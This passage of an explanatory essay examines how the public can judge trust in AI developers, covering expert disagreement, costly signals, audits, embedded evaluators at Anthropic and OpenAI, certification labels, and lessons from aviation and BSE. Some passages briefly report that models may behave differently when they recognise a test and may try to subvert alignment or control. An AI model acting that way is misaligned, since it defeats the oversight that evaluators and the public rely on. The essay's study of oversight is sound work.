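Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence laypeople have, because they can often check a prediction once its date arrives. Few people can calculate when the next eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. In 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions like this correctly. Hinton overestimated AI and LeCun underestimated it, but these errors are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

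An outsider who went through all this could reasonably conclude that the danger is a serious open question, but she could not work out who is right.

### When agreement counts for little

Goldman shows that an easy test, counting the experts who agree, can be worthless. Suppose a non-user thinks a new AI model has a 50% chance of being safe, and each expert would call it safe 80% of the time if it is and 40% of the time if it isn't. Hearing one expert call it safe should raise her belief to 67%. If a second and a third expert independently agree, it should rise to 80% and then 89%. But if they would have repeated the first expert's verdict whatever the truth, it should stay at 67%.

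Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. If she would agree 90% of the time when he is right and 75% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement raises a layperson's confidence in him only from 67% to 71%. So two independent experts who call an AI model unsafe can outweigh ten who call it safe but all took their view from one source.

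AI experts often lack this independence. Employees of one developer see the same internal data and usually gain if its share price rises. Many organisations that study catastrophic risk have received money from one foundation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Commentators who have never met may all rely on the same company report. Their agreement still has some value, because someone who looks hard for mistakes in a colleague's argument provides a partly independent check.

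Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if followers choose their leader well. If a hundred good engineers all defer to one colleague on safety, their deference is evidence that she is reliable, even though they add no new evidence about the model. It is weaker evidence if they defer to her because she is their boss.

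### Can ordinary citizens do this?

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge experts well enough for democracy to work. She tells people to check whether a speaker has expertise in the relevant field, is honest, and responds to criticism. Even a listener who can't follow the science can see that a speaker fails the last test if they repeat a claim after a public refutation without answering it. People should then accept a consensus of trustworthy experts if there is one, and otherwise suspend judgement.

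Anderson tried this on climate change, using only the first few results of a web search and prominent links from them. Wikipedia led her to a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively publish on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. It also led her to a petition against that consensus with 31,072 signatures. *Scientific American* had sampled 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate science and found only one active researcher.

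The same search is less helpful for questions about AI catastrophes, because there is no consensus to accept. A citizen who suspends judgement must also still decide how to vote. She may have good reason to support precautions even if she has no idea whether a catastrophe is likely, because the acceptance threshold is very high when the possible loss is enormous. Searching has also changed since 2011, and someone who asks Google whether AI is dangerous may now first read a summary written by Google's own AI.

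Anderson accepts that many people fail to judge experts well even though they could. She cites research in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong credentials of supposed climate experts. When an expert said that warming posed a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him trustworthy and knowledgeable, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When he said the risk was low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second did.

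Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that Goldman and Anderson have identified good criteria, but that laypeople need expertise to apply them in the disputes where they most need help. For instance, judging whether scientists agree too readily requires knowing how much they should rely on each other, which varies by field. Dissenters can also acquire the outward signs of expertise. They find allies with excellent credentials, set up their own institutions and accuse the mainstream of groupthink. Levy concludes that people mostly use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so the criteria work only for people who trusted the right sources to begin with.

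He is probably right about disputes like the one between Hinton and LeCun, where a layperson would have to weigh one side's biases against the other's. But many useful questions are easier. A job applicant doesn't need to know computer science to see that a vendor would praise its own screening tool whether or not it was fair.

### How much should a signal change a belief?

Her reasoning about the vendor can be expressed in numbers. Evidence should strengthen a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that a developer is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy developer would issue a favourable report on itself 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 80% of the time. The report should then raise her confidence to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If a trustworthy developer would pass an independent audit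 90% of the time and an untrustworthy one 30% of the time, a pass should raise her confidence from 50% to 75%.

| Evidence | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if untrustworthy | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Favourable self-report** | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| **No favourable self-report** | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| **Passed audit** | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| **Failed audit** | 10% | 70% | 13% |

These figures are invented, but the self-report is weak evidence whenever bad developers praise themselves nearly as often as good ones do. The audit is valuable because bad developers usually fail it. If they could pass 75% of the time, perhaps by choosing a lenient auditor, a pass would raise her belief to only about 55%.

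A costly signal is informative only if it costs the untrustworthy more, as the economist Michael Spence explained in 1973. Suppose that a safe system would cause $1 million of damage a year and an unsafe one $50 million, and that a binding promise to pay for all damage would bring either developer $10 million in extra profit before those payments. Only the developer of the safe system would gain by making the promise. A $5 million advertising campaign costs both developers the same, so the public cannot learn from it which system is safe.

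Individuals can send costly signals too. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep their shares.) His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere about the dangers of AI, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

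A statement against the speaker's interest works in a similar way. If a drug company funds a study that finds its drug is poor value, we have more reason to believe the result than if the study had praised the drug. Anthropic's admission that it had missed a gap in a safeguard for eleven months should raise people's trust in its honesty, although the gap should lower their trust in its competence. An admission is weaker evidence of honesty if the facts were about to come out anyway, or if it is also good advertising, which may be true of a company's warning that its product is dangerously powerful.

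Silence can be informative as well. Suppose every developer has run a safety test scored from 0 to 100, everyone knows this, and publishing a score is easy. If people assume that a silent developer scored 50, every developer with a higher score gains by publishing. Those still silent then scored between 0 and 50, so people should assume about 25, and any developer above 25 has a reason to publish. If this continues, only the developers with the worst scores stay silent.

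People often don't know whether a developer ran the test. Suppose trustworthy developers publish 90% of their results and untrustworthy ones 50%. Someone who thinks a developer is 50% likely to be trustworthy, and then sees no result, should lower that estimate to 17% if both kinds of developer always run the test, but only to 42% if each kind has a 50% chance of running it. A developer may also have a good reason for silence, such as a result that would help someone build a biological weapon. But people seem to judge silence too generously. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information.

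### Evidence that people can judge

Onora O'Neill disagrees with the view that developers should publish as much as possible. Her *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) argues that trust is valuable when people place it in the trustworthy and harmful when they don't. Polls about trust therefore offer little help to someone deciding whom to trust. An applicant who learns that most Americans have little confidence in AI companies still won't know whether a screening tool will treat her fairly.

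More disclosure may not help her either. Falling Walls' *How Intelligent Accountability Can Stop Bureaucratic Excess and Improve Governance*, a page about one of O'Neill's lectures, describes her call for standards of communication that are more relevant to people than transparency alone. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops O'Neill's argument. Experts often notice things that outsiders can't, he writes, so outsiders may judge their decisions poorly. Experts who must open their decisions to the public may then do whatever is easiest to justify. An AI developer might work on a test score that voters understand and neglect a risk that is harder to explain.

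The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, has a more demanding standard called "intelligent openness". According to *A decadal view of biodiversity informatics*, it requires information to be accessible, assessable and intelligible to the people who will use it. Anthropic's 186-page risk report is accessible to anyone online, but few non-users could assess it. An applicant could do more with one sentence reporting that a named university, not paid by the vendor, found that a tool marks down 12 of every 100 qualified people with employment gaps and 4 of every 100 without. She couldn't check the measurement, but she would know what it means for her and whom to ask about it.

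### A short procedure

A non-user with half an hour could ask five questions about a claim such as Anthropic's conclusion in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low.

1. **What exactly is the claim?** It covers catastrophes from Anthropic's own models at the time. It doesn't cover future models, other companies or everyday harms such as an unfair rejection.
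2. **Would an untrustworthy source say the same?** Probably, since a developer that wants to sell its models has an obvious reason to call them safe. The conclusion alone should barely change her mind. Anthropic's admission that its safeguards might not stop a severely misaligned model deserves more weight.
3. **Who has checked it, and what do they stand to gain?** METR reviewed the argument. It says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their cooperation to get access. It also relied partly on Anthropic's information, so its agreement is only partly independent.
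4. **What did the checker dispute?** METR agreed with the low rating, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities.
5. **What would make the answer out of date?** A more capable model.

She could accept the low rating for those models without trusting their alignment much more than before. An applicant who asks the same questions about Workday's claim that its technology looks only at job qualifications probably won't be able to answer the third, unless the lawsuit leads to an independent test whose results she can read.

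## Can audits and regulation give the public grounds for trust?

An applicant can rely on someone else to test whether a screening tool treats her fairly, as long as she has reason to think the tester could have found a serious fault and would have told the public about it. Audits and regulation are supposed to give her that reason.

### Three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues look for evidence of trustworthiness at three levels: the design of the AI system, the practices of its developer, and governance by third parties such as regulators and auditors. Their focus is on users, and some of this evidence is less useful to non-users.

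Developers can test a system, correct its faults and keep monitoring it after release. The applicant could learn from a published test of a screening tool how often the tool marks down people with gaps in their employment history. But developers can't foresee every setting in which others will use a system. Workday says its customers configure the contested features themselves, so a test of the standard version might not apply to the version that scored her.

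A company can publish its principles, create an internal review board, or have a separate team test what its engineers build. These steps might show the applicant that the company is careful, but they are weak evidence on their own. A company can improve its reputation as soon as it makes a commitment, and it often suffers little for breaking it.

Third parties can check a developer's claims, hold it to account and give people a way to seek redress. This oversight matters most to non-users, who have no contract with the vendor and can't take their business elsewhere. But Manzini and colleagues warn of a "many hands" problem. One company may train a language model, another may build a hiring tool on it, and an employer may decide how to use the tool. A job applicant would learn almost nothing about the tool from even an excellent audit of the model.

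Manzini and colleagues think justified trust needs evidence from all three levels, and that even then the evidence suggests trustworthiness but doesn't prove it. The more evidence the applicant has, the less she needs to trust anyone's motives, because she can have confidence in the safeguards instead.

### Trust in the rules

Knowles and Richards go further and argue that members of the public don't need to trust individual AI systems at all. They draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, for whom institutions depend on shared signs, norms and power. Patients recognise a doctor by her white coat, know roughly how doctors should behave, and expect someone to punish those who break the rules. An equivalent system for AI would work roughly like this:

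1. Developers document how they built and tested a system, in a standard format.
2. Expert auditors compare the documents with agreed rules about matters such as fairness.
3. Regulators with legal powers remove the systems that fail.
4. Their decisions accumulate into something like case law, which guides later audits.
5. The public sees that all this is happening, without having to read the documents.

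Because the last step is essential, Knowles and Richards want companies and regulators to announce when they find and withdraw a harmful system. Public relations advisers would probably recommend against this. Knowles and Richards may be right that punishing failures shows people the rules are working, but they don't test the claim, and people who already fear AI may remember only the failure.

A bigger problem for calibration is that people can see the violations a regulator punishes but not the ones it misses. A regulator that fined two small companies a year and announced each fine at a press conference would look effective even if it missed a hundred worse offenders.

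New York City's law on hiring software shows how much a regulator can miss. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found only 18 published audits among 391 employers. The others may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The city's enforcement department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported finding at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

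An applicant whose employment gap was due to illness would learn little even from an employer that complied, because the audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by disability. The law also sets no minimum standard. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the employer has to publish the ratio between them, 0.75, but this law allows it to keep using the tool.

### Do explanations reduce trust?

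Knowles and Richards also propose that explaining to the public how an AI system works would erode trust, because it implies that people have to understand the system to be safe from it. Passengers might similarly lose trust in an airline that began each flight with a lecture on metal fatigue.

They offer no experiment to support this, and the closest evidence is mixed. In a field experiment René Kizilcec published in 2016, 103 students on an online course graded each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for biased graders. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they read an explanation of how the adjustment worked. But the benefit disappeared when they also saw the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

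In 2023, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested how explaining the reasons for a public decision and making the algorithm available for inspection affect trust, using scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the reasons raised trust more, although the effects differed between the scenarios.

So the claim looks too strong if it covers all explanations. People who have just received bad news from an algorithm may trust it more when they learn the reasons. But Knowles and Richards mainly had in mind general accounts of a system's inner workings, given to people with no particular decision to question. These experiments don't test such accounts, so Knowles and Richards could still be right about them.

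A fall in trust would be welcome if the system deserved less of it. Explanations are also useful for lawsuits, which Knowles and Richards welcome as a way to develop norms. An applicant like Erin Kistler can hardly challenge a decision without some account of how the software reached it.

### Claims that someone can check

An auditor needs something specific to check, so Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, ask developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence and argument. "We take fairness seriously" is too vague to falsify, but an auditor could test the claim "Our tool recommends qualified applicants with employment gaps at least 95% as often as those without" if the vendor also defined "qualified".

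Brundage and colleagues describe ten ways to make such claims easier to check. Some concern institutions, such as outside audits, rewards for people who find bias, and sharing information about accidents. Others concern software and hardware, such as logs that let an auditor reconstruct what a system did, or precise measurements of the computing power a project used. Such measurements could have shown whether OpenAI ever gave its safety team the fifth of the company's computing power that it promised in 2023.

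Developers can still limit their claims to those they expect to pass an audit. A vendor might invite an audit of its tool's accuracy and say nothing about how the tool treats employment gaps. Someone other than the developer therefore needs a say in which claims the auditor tests.

Developers also disclose less than an outsider would need. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index had added indicators and companies, so the fall doesn't mean that each company had become more secretive.

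The index measures openness rather than safety, so a developer could score 100 with a dangerous model if it fully documented the dangers. Low scores matter because they mean outside experts have less information to check on everyone else's behalf. The companies were especially secretive about training data and about how their models affect people after release.

### Assessors inside the companies

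Developers have recently begun to let outsiders see much more than they publish. Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release, although OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests just before release miss serious risks. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, the risk depends heavily on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

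Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place in large banks.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of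 how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception.

Non-users will read only what is published about an audit, so for them the terms of publication are as important as the auditor's access. Those terms vary a lot, even between METR's projects at Anthropic.

| Assessment | What the assessors see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument** (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing |
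| **METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed** (November 2026) | Interviews and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
| **METR's employee-like access at Anthropic** (terms announced October 2026) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic has no veto and can redact only certain categories, such as customer data; METR can criticise redactions |
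| **OpenAI's four assessors** (November 2026) | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

A developer's formal powers don't show how much it will hide. Anthropic could have blocked the October review altogether, but it removed nothing. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe that review as relatively lightweight and based only on the risk report, so it probably contained little that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

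Critics doubt that these arrangements amount to oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, lacks independence, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but thinks the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

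Gyges's point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Developers already choose which outsiders to give access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its then-latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

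Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what assessors should see or how they should report, and no agreed way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has more to gain from public trust in AI than a charity would.

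Still, Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR as a check, because assessors like METR can find and publish faults even though they can't make a company act on them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and crude to provide much evidence about risk. METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to change the public version. METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

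### What METR found in November

METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research shows the value and limits of inside access. That speed matters to the public because AI that accelerates AI research could leave people less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour.

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, so the public wording understated what it privately thought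 possible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.4, and someone with only the public version had no way to find out the actual figure.

Bot Mutiny also summarises METR's own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

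This estimate doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because it compares progress now with progress in the past, not with progress without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic may therefore have been right that the factor was below two. METR found a fault of emphasis, a kind that a reader without access can't detect.

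Readers of METR's assessment have a similar problem. According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But the same reason could also be used to withhold embarrassing evidence. METR saw the evidence and listed what it could and couldn't discuss, but most people will have to trust METR about the parts it couldn't discuss.

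Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the cancellation doesn't show that the answer was bad. A sceptical reader may still count it against the company, since someone could have verified the division.

METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures make METR more credible, but they also show how much it depends on the company it is judging.

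Most people heard a much shorter version. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to "an independent monitoring group". This fairly summarizes the central estimate, but whether METR counts as "independent" depends on how much weight one gives to its reliance on Anthropic for access.

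### What the law requires

A law can give an assessor authority that a voluntary agreement can't. The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, so vendors will have to manage risks, document their systems and keep logs, and employers will have to tell applicants that they are using it. A company that breaks these rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

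These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but a European applicant who has heard that the EU regulates AI may assume that somebody is already enforcing the postponed rules, and so trust the tool that scores her more than she should.

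Even after the rules take effect, most vendors of hiring software will assess their own compliance and then put the CE mark on their products. Shoppers know the mark from toys and kettles, and a job applicant who sees it might reasonably assume that an inspector has tested the software.

### Do labels help people tell good systems from bad?

A certification label can convey an audit's result to people who will never read the audit. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. Participants trusted AI more, and were more willing to use it, when it carried a label, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about data protection more than worries about a system's performance.

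Later results were less encouraging for labels. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, but did raise it among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. If that holds for other issuers, a government label would do little to raise trust among the many Americans who doubt that their government can regulate AI, and a label from METR would do little among people who have never heard of METR.

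Neither study shows whether labels improve resolution. Both measured whether a label raises trust, but neither compared a label that only good systems can get with one that bad systems can get too. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose one screening tool deserves trust of 0.90 and another 0.50, the public trusts both at 0.60, and a label raises trust by 0.15.

| Who gets the label | Trust in the good tool | Trust in the bad tool | Average error |
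|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **Only the good tool** | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.125 |
| **Both** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| **Only the bad tool** | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.275 |

A label that both tools can get raises trust without reducing the average error, because it replaces undertrust in the good tool with overtrust in the bad one. A strict label would help even more if people also lowered their trust in tools without it, but to do that they would need to know that the label exists and that good vendors nearly always get it.

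Something like the last row happened with privacy seals for websites. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. A stricter rival's seal had some positive value. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly checks, and the company agreed to pay $200,000.

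A better experiment would show participants several AI systems whose error rates the researchers know, give some participants strict labels and others lax ones, and ask how often they expect each system to fail. Good labels should widen the gap between people's trust in good systems and in bad ones.

### What aviation shows

Airline passengers depend on machines they can't inspect. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules and certifies aircraft, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but can't impose them. Under international rules, such investigations aim to prevent accidents, not assign blame, which gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes.

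No US airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died. In an AP-NORC poll the following month, 64% of Americans called air travel safe, down from 71% a year earlier. That is a small drop after such a disaster. Crash investigations can't explain all of this trust, since people also see thousands of aircraft land safely every day. Investigations probably build trust mainly by making flying safer, which gives people a good safety record to rely on.

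The same system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that could push the nose down had reacted to a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing had not told the regulator or pilots enough about the software. In a Boeing survey that a congressional committee later obtained, 39% of responding employees who did this certification work said they had perceived undue pressure.

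Besides the failure of delegation, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash while Boeing worked on a software fix. It did so even though it had estimated after that crash that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Passengers who trusted the FAA had good grounds to do so because of its record, but their trust was still too high.

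AI developers, too, do much of their own safety assessment because they know their systems best. In some ways, AI is also harder to oversee than aircraft. Plane crashes are widely reported, but few people hear about it when an AI system wrongly rejects someone. An aircraft design may also stay in service for decades, while METR's judgment that Anthropic's July models posed low catastrophic risk could be outdated by the next model.

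### Five conditions

An audit gives the public good grounds for trust only if the auditor is independent enough to report bad news, has access to the relevant evidence, and is competent to interpret it. The auditor must also be able to publish the result in a form that shows what is missing, and someone must be able to impose sanctions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

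| | US air accident investigation | METR at Anthropic | New York hiring audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Separate federal agency | Takes no payment, but needs Anthropic's permission | Employer or vendor hires the auditor |
| **Access** | Legal right to evidence | Broad, but revocable | Mostly data from employers or vendors |
| **Competence** | Specialist investigators | High for advanced models | Varies; the law requires no particular qualification |
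| **Publication** | Full public reports | Public reports with redactions | Summary on a website |
| **Sanctions** | The FAA can ground aircraft | None | Fines for skipping the audit, none for a bad result |

One weak condition can make an audit likely to fail even when the others are strong. Suppose an auditor has a 90% chance of seeing the evidence of a serious fault, an 80% chance of recognising it, a 90% chance of being willing to report it and an 80% chance of being allowed to publish it. If there is then a 50% chance that someone forces the developer to fix the fault, the whole process has only a 26% chance of working (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). Giving the auditor perfect access would raise this to 29%, while making enforcement 90% likely would raise it to 47%.

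These numbers are invented, but companies and assessors have recently put most of their effort into access, while METR still can't make Anthropic change anything. For the job applicant, access has to come first. Nobody with METR's skills has had comparable access to the tool that scored her, so a regulator with the power to ban it wouldn't yet know whether it should.

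## Do public information and deliberation improve calibration?

Even if someone with METR's skills tested the tool that scored the applicant, the applicant would still have to hear about the result and understand it. Officials and companies often assume that people distrust a technology mainly because they lack information, and will accept it once they are told the facts. Critics call this assumption the deficit model. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes it as treating public disagreement with official positions as simple ignorance of technical facts.

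The deficit model has some support. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science had more favourable attitudes to it, though the correlation was small. In 2019 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that the strongest opponents of genetically modified (GM) food knew the least about the subject but thought they knew the most. But the model assumes that the official position is right. If a technology deserves distrust, learning the facts about it should lower people's trust.

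### Reassurance about beef

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through British cattle. Ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe, and in May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. By the time a public inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in 2000, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying of the human form of the disease.

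The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) cleared the government of lying. Officials believed that the risk to people was remote, and they wanted to prevent an alarmist over-reaction. They had also introduced precautions in case they were wrong. But some of their statements didn't explain that beef was safe only if everyone observed those precautions, so the public got the impression that BSE couldn't infect humans. The inquiry found that officials didn't conceal the growing scientific evidence against their view, but they never told the public that human infection now seemed more likely.

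The government also failed to warn enforcers that human lives might depend on the precautions. The inquiry found that enforcement was less rigorous because people widely believed BSE was harmless to humans. So the reassurance probably made beef less safe while making people trust it more. When the truth came out, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government told them about other risks.

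The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* reports that officials also wanted to protect beef exports, although the inquiry concluded that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Such an inquiry is better at establishing who knew what than at measuring trust. It judged officials with hindsight and couldn't compare the British public with a similar public that had heard franker warnings. Its point about conditions also applies to AI. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low mainly because their capabilities were limited, and a minister who shortened that to "AI is safe" would make the same mistake by omitting the condition.

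### The GM Nation debate

After BSE, several official reports urged the British government to hold a dialogue with the public about risks. From 3 June to 18 July 2003, the government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, report that about 20,000 people attended open meetings and that the organisers received 36,553 feedback questionnaires. The organisers also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population for ten closed groups, which met twice and explored the subject during the two weeks in between.

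The organisers concluded that people were generally uneasy about GM crops and grew more concerned as they learned more. Some newspapers treated the questionnaires as an opinion poll, and the Daily Mail announced that nine out of ten people had voted no. But anyone could fill in a questionnaire, so people with strong views were more likely to do so. To check the result, the evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people. Only 36% opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). In *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) used the survey to show that the questionnaires weren't fully representative and that many people were ambivalent. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% thought we don't know enough about the long-term health effects of GM food, but 56% thought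 GM crops could benefit people in developing countries.

The closed groups are a better test of the deficit model, because their members hadn't volunteered out of strong feelings. Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that over the two weeks members became more convinced of some benefits, notably medical ones, but also more worried about the risks. Under the deficit model, their worries should have shrunk.

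However, no comparison group filled in the questionnaire twice without studying the subject, so we can't be sure that information caused the change. On health, the groups may also have moved further from the truth. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, though less evidence was available in 2003.

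### People who know more about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how much of their written assignments they would let a chatbot do, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra right answer went with a rating about 0.05 lower, so two students who were ten answers apart would differ by about half a point. Many people nonetheless expect the deficit model to hold for AI. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose people who knew more about AI.

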